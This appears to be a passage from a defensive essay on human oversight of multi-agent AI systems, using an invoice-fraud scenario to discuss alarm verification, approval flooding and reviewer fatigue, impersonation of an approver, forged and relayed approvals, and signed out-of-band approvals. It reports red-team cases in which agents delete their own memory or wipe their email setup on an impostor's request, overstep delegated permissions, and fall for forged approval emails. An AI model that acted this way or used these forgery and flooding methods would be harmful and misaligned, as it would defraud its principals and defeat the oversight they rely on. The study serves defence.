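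To check the alarm about the orchestrator, the gateway could read the supplier database's change log itself and show the controller which accounts changed today, who changed them and which approvals the changes had. An empty log would be strong evidence against the alarm. If the log showed six changes without approvals, she would have good reason to stop the run, whatever prompted the subagent to write.

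The agents must not have access to the log. Ditz and colleagues warn that if an AI system can access its log files, an attacker can use the system to hide forbidden operations. Fetching the original also fails when the original is itself deceptive, as with the altered invoice.

A second agent can help if it has different evidence. Dykstra notes that two models with the same prompts, tools and data provide redundancy without real independence. In *Agents of Chaos*, the two agents that rejected the warning about their owner's stolen accounts each treated the other's rejection as confirmation. One called this "good redundancy", but both had relied on the same Discord account. In another case from the paper, a researcher separately asked each of the two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they compared notes, the first recognised the pattern and warned the second,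 which then asked their owner for guidance. This warning added new evidence because it was based on a request the first agent had received itself.

The company should therefore give the second agent a question rather than the alarm, which could pass on the planted text or at least suggest the answer. It might ask, "Did any supplier accounts change today without an approval?" and give the agent access to the database but not to the invoices. The two agents might still make the same mistake, such as overlooking approvals that the purchasing department records somewhere else.

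The controller could call someone in the purchasing department who would know what changed today, using a number from the company directory, and ask about it before mentioning what the alarm claims. The call is useful only if the contact knows something that didn't come from the agent. It is easier to choose this contact before an emergency than during one. Ditz and colleagues' model of human oversight also includes a direct route for ordinary users to report problems to the overseer. Because these reports don't pass through any agent, the overseer can use them to check an alarm.

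### When an untrusted source may be right

The hardest alarms to handle come entirely from untrusted text. Suppose a stranger emails the accounts department to warn that someone has broken into a supplier's mailbox and is sending altered invoices. The subagent passes on the warning with a label that lists an unknown sender outside the company as the only source. The warning could still be true, as it would be in the original invoice case.

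There is a reasonable case for discarding such alarms. Anyone can send an email, an attacker can send thousands, and each takes some of the controller's time. She also can't learn much from the message itself, since an attacker could write the same words as an honest stranger.

A rule to discard alarms based entirely on untrusted text would remove some of the alarms the company most needs. A warning about an odd typeface on an invoice, for example, is based entirely on untrusted text, because the evidence of tampering is in the tampered document. The same is true of almost any alarm about prompt injection, so the company would discard most reports of the attack it was trying to stop.

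The two agents that received the warning about their owner's accounts made a milder version of this mistake. They were right not to obey a stranger, but they never seriously considered that the warning might be true. When the researcher offered other ways to prove his identity, one agent replied that accepting them would let him decide what counted as proof, because he controlled those methods. As the study notes, this reasoning is sound, but it would leave an owner who really had lost his accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust. An agreed phone number, stored in advance where neither the agents nor the attacker could change it, would have let an honest owner regain that trust without helping an impostor.

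A label should change how the company verifies an alarm. If the only sources are untrusted, the gateway can keep the claim, remove its instructions and contact details, and require evidence from another source before anyone does something irreversible. If the alarm comes from the company's own database, the controller can first check whether the subagent understood the record correctly.

The controller may not have time to finish checking before the payment run. Dykstra suggests that an autonomous defence agent could contain a threat temporarily but need an operator's confirmation before making lasting changes. Similarly, the controller could hold the £18,400 payment to one supplier while she makes a call, and let the other payments go ahead. With the invented numbers above, there are about 28 false alarms for each true one before any checking. If a hold would prevent the whole loss, it is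 worth placing as long as it costs less than about £660, which a short delay to one payment probably does. Stopping every payment the company makes could easily cost more than that, so she would need better evidence to justify it.

An attacker could still use false alarms to delay honest suppliers repeatedly. The gateway can limit this by making each hold expire after a few hours unless somebody finds evidence to renew it, and by refusing to place a second hold based on the same evidence. It should also withdraw an alarm when the reason for it is gone. Dykstra proposes measuring invalidation latency, the time a system takes to recognise that an earlier conclusion no longer applies. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the accusation against the supplier should have ended when the goods arrived, but the model never checked its stock again, and the threats continued for weeks.

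## Flooding and the limits of human attention

Checking an alarm takes time, so an attacker could defeat the checks by flooding the controller with more messages than she can examine. She may then approve a bad request because she is tired of reading messages, or miss a genuine alarm among dozens of false ones.

If she gives up and stops answering, bad approval requests expire and the attacker gains nothing from them. Genuine alarms also go unread, which makes them useless. The company can therefore limit approval requests fairly strictly, but it has to be more careful about limiting alarms.

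### An attack on availability

In Ditz and colleagues' threat model of human oversight, flooding fits best under denial of service, which covers attacks on a system's availability. Their examples are technical, such as overloading the network that the overseer's software runs on, so including attacks on the overseer's attention extends the category. However, they count the overseer's self-control among the things to protect and note that fatigue can impair it.

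An overloaded person may keep clicking "approve", which can be harder to notice than an overloaded server that stops responding. Network defenders usually try to separate human traffic from automated traffic and restrict the latter, but this defence works poorly here because all of the controller's escalations come from software.

Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Overseers can also become overloaded without an attacker. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more activity than people can properly review. They warn that this can happen unnoticed, long before it leads to a visible failure.

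Doctors have faced the same problem. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, one doctor describes getting 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each. That is two to three and a half hours of work a day, and the doctor's schedule left no time for it. If the controller were already this overloaded, an attacker would need to add very few messages to flood them.

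### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a software guard that gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score. The guard lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, $r$, is the chance that they catch a dangerous request:

$$r = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

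Here $\ell$ is the number of requests the person has reviewed, including the current one, and $C$ is the number they can review before they become less careful. Each review beyond $C$ lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose $C$ is 25 and an attacker hides one bad request behind 50 routine actions. A cautious guard that escalates 88% of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of them, so the bad request is the 45th. By then the reviewer's reliability has fallen to $1 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.6$, and the bad request has a 40% chance of getting through. A more selective guard that escalates 26% sends 13 routine actions, so the bad request is the 14th, which is within $C$, and the reviewer catches it.

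The attacker can respond by sending more requests. With the selective guard, bad requests start to get through after roughly 100 routine actions, and by about 250 they succeed 80% of the time. According to Turan, the guard adds headroom but does not protect indefinitely.

This example takes for granted that both guards escalate the bad request. In practice, a guard that escalates less will also let more dangerous actions run without review. Turan therefore ran a second simulation, with 125 actions, that counted both the dangerous actions the guard missed and those a tired reviewer approved:

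| Reviews before care declines ($C$) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating selectively. But the safest guard still escalated about two thirds or more of the actions, so these results don't support asking only rarely. The failure rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, including disguised commands.

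### When another request is worth sending

The formula also implies a rule for deciding whether to escalate one more action once the reviewer has started to tire. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is dangerous, and let $D$ be the number of dangerous requests the reviewer can expect to see later. Escalating the action prevents $p \times r$ dangerous actions on average, but the extra review also causes about $0.02 \times D$ later misses. If all the dangerous actions are equally harmful, escalation is worthwhile when

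$$p > \frac{0.02 \times D}{r}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and one dangerous request still to come, the threshold is about 3.3%. In the earlier example, 5% of requests to change bank details were fraudulent, so the controller should still see them. A query about a missing purchase-order number might have a 0.1% chance of causing similar harm, so it could wait until the next morning.

Kodathala and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with a different model of fatigue, in which each prompt made the simulated approver more likely to accept the next one. In their central setting, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the gateway never asked for approval, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. The last policy did only slightly better than asking about everything, and the ranking changed when the researchers altered their assumptions about fatigue.

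### What the model leaves out

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, the two-point decline and the 20% floor, and didn't test any people. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, which no real reviewer is, and never recovers after a break. A controller who sees 45 requests over a week may be much more careful than one who sees them in an hour, but the formula treats them alike.

The labels for which actions were dangerous are also one person's judgement. As a check, Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The three reviewers agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

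Escalating everything can be worse than escalating selectively if people become less reliable as requests accumulate and the guard can tell some harmless actions from dangerous ones. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Without that decline in reliability, sending people more requests can't reduce safety in this model, so the main question is whether the decline happens and what causes it.

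### Evidence from clinics and code review

Some of the best human data come from medical software that interrupts clinicians with reminders and drug warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, including almost 1.3 million reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

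The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders, though an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results support alert fatigue but not the shape of Turan's curve. In Turan's model, a person can review $C$ requests with no loss of care, and care depends only on the running total. Among the clinicians, the acceptance rate with three extra reminders per visit would be about a third of the original ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), however many reminders they had seen that month. For the controller, this suggests that a burst of messages about one invoice could do more harm than the same number spread over a week.

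The comparison is imperfect. Ancker and colleagues didn't control how many reminders each clinician received, and clinicians who get more may differ in other ways. Dismissing a reminder can also be the right decision. The findings are more relevant to missed alarms than to approvals given out of fatigue, because the easy click in a clinic dismisses a warning, while on an approval screen it lets an action go ahead.

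In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviewing periods to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

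Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right. If habituation is the cause, it starts early, because the median reviewer completed only 17 reviews. A curve that stays flat for the first 25 reviews would again fit this gradual change poorly.

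The user study by Hossain and colleagues can't settle the question either, because each participant made only 12 decisions.

There is also evidence that people miss genuine alarms. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and sometimes switched them off. Similarly, 80 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) involved users of coding agents who had switched off approval prompts. An attacker might therefore flood the controller with messages to make her turn off the channel herself.

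Asking people whether they feel tired may not reveal the problem. Some staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from alerts they found useless, because they had stopped relying on them.

Too few requests could also make reviewers less effective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose skill and awareness when an automated system rarely needs them. Turan's formula doesn't include this effect, so it may overstate the safety of very selective guards.

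### Measuring a company's own reviewers

A company can estimate how its own controller's reliability changes with load instead of assuming a curve. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known bad requests to the approval queue and comparing how many the reviewers catch with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The company could repeat the test on quiet and busy days. The gateway would have to block the test requests even if the controller approved them. The company would also need enough test requests, because with only five on busy days, one more catch would raise the rate from 60% to 80%.

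Reid and colleagues also propose capping each reviewer's workload, based on measures such as how long requests wait and how long people spend reading them. Above the cap, the company can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the 50-action example, a second reviewer would halve the load to about 23 requests each, which is within Turan's assumed capacity, but an attacker could respond by sending twice as many requests.

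### Limiting what agents can send

Kodathala and colleagues tested seven agent runtimes for flooding and found that none of them limits it within a run. In five of the runtimes, an agent raised 20 approval requests in a single turn. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a security design that also lacks such a limit, and leaves a cap on escalations to future work.

ASU, the approval gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, has several limits:

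- it merges identical retries and shows one pending request per session;
- each session can make six calls a minute;
- each user can have three pending requests across all sessions;
- three refusals lock the requester out.

A simple calculation helps explain why flooding still succeeded about half the time in the simulations despite these limits. If the approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability $q$, an attacker who can make $n$ attempts succeeds with probability

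$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.2$, an attacker has a 49% chance of success in three attempts and a 99% chance in 20, so the lockout helps a lot. A clearer approval card could also help. If it cut $q$ to 0.05, the chance of success in three attempts would fall to 14%.

Merging duplicates has the best support from human data, since repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that Ancker and colleagues studied. But an attacker can change the amount by a penny to avoid a rule that merges only identical requests. The gateway could instead group all requests about one supplier on one screen, as long as the reviewer still approves each action separately. If one approval covered the whole group, an attacker could hide a new bank account among routine address changes.

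Grouping alarms needs similar care, because five subagents reporting the same problem may be stronger evidence than one. The gateway should show how many subagents reported it and which documents they had read. If all five had read the same altered invoice, the controller would know she had only one source.

A lockout should apply only to approval requests. Suppose planted text leads an honest subagent to make three bad requests, all of which the controller refuses. If the lockout also blocks alarms, the attacker will have silenced the subagent without taking control of it, and the subagent can't warn her when it later finds evidence of fraud.

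### When a limit silences a true alarm

ASU handles approval requests, but a company might apply the same shared cap of three pending messages to alarms. An attacker who controls one subagent could then open three sessions and send a false alarm from each. The gateway would reject any further alarm, even one from an honest subagent that had found the altered invoice. The attack succeeds if the three false alarms stay pending until the payment run, whether or not the controller believes them. Without the cap, however, the attacker could send a hundred false alarms and make the true one hard to find.

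The way out is to stop subagents from competing for the same places. Suppose the controller works with ten subagents and takes two minutes to read each message. A compromised subagent sends 60 false alarms, and an honest one then sends a true alarm:

| Arrangement | What happens to the true alarm |
|---|---|
| No cap, messages in order of arrival | It waits two hours behind the 60 false alarms |
| Shared cap of three pending messages | The gateway turns it away for as long as the attacker keeps the places full |
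| A separate queue for each subagent, taken in turn | It waits at most 18 minutes, behind one message from each of the other nine |

When each subagent has its own queue, sending more messages no longer helps the attacker much, because the other 59 false alarms wait in the compromised subagent's queue. The gateway can replace them with a single notice to the controller that this subagent has sent 59 more messages, which is useful evidence if it normally sends two a day.

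Separate queues fail if the attacker can get the orchestrator to start more subagents, because each new subagent would get its own queue. Reid and colleagues recommend, for other reasons, a limit on how many subagents can run at once, which would also help here. Giving each orchestrator one queue for all its subagents would also stop the attacker from gaining queues, but a compromised subagent could then block the others under the same orchestrator. It seems better to limit how many subagents can contact the controller.

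Even 18 minutes may be too long, so the company might put severe alarms at the front of the queue. If subagents decide what is severe, an attacker will mark every false alarm as severe. An honest subagent may also exaggerate, as the model in the simulated vending business did when it threatened its supplier.

The gateway could instead decide how severe an alarm is, using facts it can check. Some facts are too easy for an attacker to exploit. If every alarm about today's payment run counts as severe, the attacker only has to mention the payment run. A record of an unapproved account change is much harder to fake, assuming the agents can't write to the change log. But requiring such a record would send some true alarms to the ordinary queues, because a warning about an odd typeface on an invoice, for example, has no such record to support it.

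A small allowance would cover some of those cases. Each subagent could mark one alarm a day as severe without proof, which limits ten subagents to ten such alarms, or about 20 minutes of the controller's time. An attacker who controls one subagent gets one false severe alarm a day. Planted text could still trick an honest subagent into using its allowance before the real fraud later that day. The gateway should therefore put any further alarm from that subagent in the ordinary queue, and restore the allowance if somebody confirms the first alarm was true.

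The company can also work out how many subagents one person can serve. If $N$ subagents each have a queue, and each message takes $t$ minutes, she will read the message at the front of any queue within $N \times t$ minutes, as long as severe alarms don't interrupt her. If each message takes two minutes and she must read it within half an hour, she can serve at most 15 subagents. With 40, she might not read a true alarm for 80 minutes, so the company would need more reviewers, fewer subagents messaging her, or an automatic hold on the payment named in the alarm until she has read it.

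## Impersonating the accountable human

An attacker who can forge the controller's reply doesn't need to tire her out or persuade her. If the invoice subagent receives a convincing "yes" to the new bank account, she may never learn that anybody asked for one. The subagent could get a false approval in several ways:

- impersonation: somebody writes to the subagent in the company chat under the controller's name;
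- a fabricated approval: the altered invoice contains a line stating that she approved the change last week;
- a relayed approval: another agent reports that she has agreed, although that agent has no authority to approve anything;
- a misdirected request: the subagent asks the wrong person, who says yes;
- self-approval: the subagent opens the approval page in a browser where she is signed in, and presses the button.

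In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that text planted on a web page led browser agents to approve access their users had never asked for. The service blocked these approvals when it checked them against the user's task.

A gateway that accepts only approvals signed on the controller's phone would stop most of these attacks. But many of her replies aren't approvals. If the subagent asks which of two invoices is current, the answer arrives as ordinary text, and an impostor could steer the work by answering in her place. In a company without a gateway, the agent also has to judge for itself who is writing.

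### A changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* has some of the best examples of agents making that judgement. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Each also had an owner who had set it up and could change its permissions. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions.

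In Case 8, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the user ID, a number that stays the same when the display name changes, did not belong to Chris.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

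The impostor's user ID didn't match the owner's in the private channel either, but Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. The study suggests writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. This would have helped, but Ash could edit those instructions, so an impostor who fooled it once might have persuaded it to replace the ID. A gateway could store the ID more safely and do the check itself.

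Subagents are especially exposed to this attack because each starts with its own context. A new subagent is in much the same position as Ash in the private channel, since it has no memory of someone trying the same trick on another subagent an hour earlier.

An impostor also gains a great deal from being believed. In another case from the study, a researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave the Discord server, and Ash kept agreeing to go. When the real owner then wrote that the server belonged to Ash, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

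### Confirmation from the person who asked

Agents can ask the wrong person for approval before acting. In Case 1, a researcher named Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

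Ash then wiped its local email setup and lost access to its mail. The email itself was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Asking for confirmation before a destructive step was sensible, but Ash got it from the person who had made the request, so the second "yes" added nothing to the first. The owner, whose email it was, found out only afterwards.

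The invoice subagent would make the same mistake if it emailed the address on the altered invoice to ask whether the change of bank details was genuine. The attacker controls that mailbox and would confirm the change every time the subagent asked.

Case 15, the false warning about an owner's stolen accounts, had a similar weakness. Both agents accepted a reply from the suspect Discord account, "I am still me, your creator," as proof that it was genuine. They were right, but this check couldn't have exposed a hijacker, who would have written much the same thing.

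These are case studies, and the researchers did not try to estimate failure rates. The agents also ran on different models. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while the two agents in Case 15 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't show that a copied name fools agents more easily than an email does. A few failed attacks don't prove an agent safe either, since several researchers had tried and failed to pose as an owner before one of them succeeded through a private channel.

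### Approvals that exist only in text

Instead of posing as the controller in a live conversation, an attacker can use a document that claims she has already approved the change. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that includes the words "this request has been approved by the department head". Like a false sender's name, these words contain no instruction for a filter to detect. The request's legitimacy depends on whether the department head really approved the refund, which the email can't prove.

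Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their analysis on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which the sender may share it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions. A fabricated approval falsely indicates that a condition for an action has been met, and the action would be appropriate if that were true.

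One test of existing filters used 4,200 pairs of work emails, written to differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed some authority, for instance that company policy had already authorised the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it made an ordinary request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for prompt injection, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The filters received only the emails, not a record of what the user had authorised, so they could not check whether the claimed authority was real.

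A claim of authority made little difference on its own. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant running Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

Fabricated approvals worked much better once an attacker could refine them. In a separate test of 150 scenarios, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to trick another copy into sending a reply its user hadn't authorised. It could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases and the revised ones in 96.7%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4%.

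The most common method was to quote a forged earlier message from the user in the email. The model recognised the approval in the original email as the sender's claim, but treated the same approval as the user's own instruction when it appeared in the forged quotation. Some emails dated the forged message after a genuine restriction, so that the user seemed to have changed their mind. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

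The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt and got feedback after each failure, advantages most fraudsters would lack. The action at stake was only an email reply. A model might be more careful with £18,400, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Why rules about wording can't solve the problem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some genuine requests. Suppose the subagent reads a line stating that the controller approved the new account, and has no way to check it. A genuine note and a forged one can contain exactly the same words. If the subagent acts on such a line with probability $p$, then

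$$P(\text{acts} \mid \text{forged}) + P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{genuine}) = p + (1-p) = 1$$

When a forged approval looks the same as a genuine one, a subagent accepts both at the same rate, $p$. A subagent that accepts only 5% of these forgeries therefore refuses 95% of the matching genuine approvals. Training can change $p$, but the rates of accepted forgeries and refused genuine approvals will still add up to 100%.

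The argument depends on the subagent being unable to check the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such indistinguishable cases will always exist, since this depends on what the agent can verify. They list cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, and consulting outside records as possible ways to check.

The company therefore has a fairly simple solution for approvals, even if prompt injection in general remains unsolved. Suppose a share $v$ of the controller's genuine approvals are in the gateway's records, where an attacker can't write, and the gateway refuses all others. No forged text gets through, and the gateway wrongly refuses only a share $1-v$ of her genuine approvals. If she forgets to use the approval page one time in fifty, it wrongly refuses 2% of them, and she can correct this by approving the request on the page.

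Rules and permissions need the same protection as individual approvals. In Case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a list of supposedly banned members and "holidays" with special rules, including one on which agents could send professional emails on request without permission. Ash removed people on the list from the server. In the invoice case, an attacker who could edit the company's payment policy page could similarly make the controller's approval seem unnecessary.

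### Approvals passed on by other agents

A relayed approval can be false even if no agent is lying. Suppose the controller tells a purchasing subagent, "Fine, go ahead," meaning that it may update a supplier's address. The purchasing subagent reports to the orchestrator that she has approved "the supplier changes", and the orchestrator takes this to include the supplier's new bank account and tells the invoice subagent to enter it.

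Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models extend permissions in this way without any attacker. In 100 invented scenarios, a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an internal task the user had authorised, such as opening a ticket, and to message an outside contact, which the user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12%.

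In another test, the user had delegated one kind of task and the assistant then received a request outside it. The models also carried out fewer of these requests when they had already handled some legitimate ones and could see how the user's permission worked in practice. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. A subagent that an orchestrator has just started for one task will usually lack that history.

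Developers have begun to write guidance on how much weight an agent should give another agent's messages. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines a "principal" as someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. When one copy of Claude directs others, the orchestrator is a principal for its subagents. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents send back, including any instructions, as information.

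By this standard, the purchasing subagent's message is evidence that the controller may have approved something, and the orchestrator shouldn't treat it as her approval. The guidance gives less protection when the orchestrator tells the invoice subagent that the controller has agreed, because that message comes from a principal. Yet the orchestrator has no more authority to approve a bank change than the purchasing subagent had.

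*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the constitution doesn't really consider communication between agents. That is a little harsh, since it has passages on subagents, but they are short, and Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance on systems with several agents. Stating the intended behaviour also doesn't guarantee it. The model that accepted forged quotations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test was a Claude model.

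Anthropic distinguishes messages that loosen restrictions from messages that tighten them. If unverified text in a user's message is attributed to the business running the service, Claude should be wary of giving it extra trust, but can be less wary if following the text would make Claude more cautious. Similarly, the invoice subagent could hold a payment, but never release one, because of an unsigned message in the controller's name. The hold should expire unless somebody confirms it, just like a hold based on an alarm.

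The company can avoid most of the difficulty by letting agents pass on only a reference to an approval. For example, the orchestrator tells the invoice subagent, "The controller approved request 4471." When the subagent tries to change a bank account, the gateway looks up request 4471, finds an approval for a change of address, and refuses. The gateway relies on the approval record, so the result doesn't depend on how many agents relayed the message or how they worded it.

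Permissions that an orchestrator gives to its subagents can work in a similar way. *Delegation as Data* (2026) describes a demonstration with OpenClaw in which the orchestrator writes a record of what a subagent may do before starting it. The record can include limits on files, commands and time, and software checks the subagent's actions against it. This constrains the subagent much more firmly than an instruction in a prompt. However, the orchestrator decides how much to delegate, usually guided by its own prompts, so a misled orchestrator could still permit too much.

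The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, uses the term "attenuation" for the principle that authority should narrow as people or systems pass it on, and warns that authority may expand without clear limits. Under this principle, the orchestrator can give the invoice subagent permission to read and query invoices, but not to approve a bank change, because the orchestrator never had that permission.

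### Proving who replied

The gateway could identify the controller by her permanent user ID, by a signature from her phone, or both. It could also use a directory to decide whom to ask in the first place. These measures stop different attacks:

| Attack or error | Permanent user ID | Directory the agents can't edit | Approval signed on her phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies her display name | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
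| Somebody takes over her chat account | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| An invoice states that she approved | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Another agent reports that she approved | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| The subagent picks the wrong person to ask | No effect | Stops it | Stops the approval, but the wrong person has read the request |
| The subagent presses the button in her browser | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

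The signed approval provides most of the protection, provided that the gateway checks whose key signed it. Checking user IDs is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and also protects ordinary chat replies, which she won't want to sign one by one.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, suggests requiring stronger proof for riskier requests. A signed-in session may be enough for a routine request, but a riskier one should need something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

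An existing standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can deliver such requests out-of-band, over a route the agent can neither read nor write to. Most sign-ins begin when a person opens a page. With CIBA, software starts the process:

1. The gateway sends the company's sign-in service the controller's ID and a short message about the request.
2. The sign-in service contacts the phone she registered earlier.
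3. She accepts or refuses on the phone.
4. The gateway gets the result from the sign-in service.

The subagent never handles her answer, so nothing written in its chat can replace it. The gateway must start the process, because whoever starts it writes the short message she sees. CIBA alone proves only that she accepted a request with that message. To tie her answer to one bank account, the company would have to add the details of the action, for which Vuppala points to another standard, Rich Authorization Requests.

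Her approval should also expire. If she approves a payment on Monday and the subagent doesn't make it until Friday, the supplier could report a stolen mailbox in between. Vuppala adds that the system should recheck the approver's authority just before it acts. Otherwise, a payment could go out on Friday because of an approval from someone who moved to another department on Tuesday.

Once the controller's phone is hard to imitate, an impostor has good reason to attack the procedure for replacing it. The impostor could call the IT department posing as the controller, report her phone lost, register a new one and then sign anything in her name. Before registering a new phone, the company could require her to appear in person or have two colleagues vouch for her. It could also send a notice of the change to her old phone and wait a day before letting the new one approve payments, while a deputy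 covers for her.

### Sending the request to the right person

Agents can send messages to the wrong person even without an attacker. At the start of *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers told agents to email a greeting to each of the other people in the lab, giving them only names. Some agents failed to find the correct address, and the researchers had to redirect them. A misdirected greeting does little harm, but a misdirected request to approve a supplier's new bank details would reveal the account number, and the recipient might answer it.

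An attacker could cause the same error by adding a line to the invoice such as "for urgent changes, contact the payments approval desk", followed by an address the attacker controls. If the subagent chooses its own recipients, it may well write to that address.

The company can prevent this with a recipient directory that the agents can't edit. The subagent specifies only the type of matter, such as a change to a supplier's bank account, and the gateway looks up who is responsible and which account or phone to contact. The directory in *A2H* also matches a problem to a person, but the agent does the lookup. To rule out planted addresses, a company should leave the lookup to the gateway and give the subagent no other way to send messages.

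The directory should list who may read a request separately from who may approve it. A shared accounts mailbox may be a sensible place to send a query about a missing invoice number, but five people read it, and any of them could answer an approval request in the controller's place.

Anyone who can edit the directory can redirect every request in the company, so attackers have a reason to target it. Changing an approver's entry should require a second person's approval, and the gateway should notify the outgoing approver at the old address. If somebody changes the controller's entry without her knowledge, the notice gives her a chance to object before the next payment run.

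### What identity standards cover so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on identity for AI agents but has not yet produced a standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify and authorise agents, keep records of their actions that nobody can later deny, and limit prompt injection. Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST's website still marked the paper as a draft in June.

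*Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard that CIBA extends, among the candidate standards. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help expose a fabricated approval. The project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help less if the supplier's own AI agent wrote to the invoice subagent.

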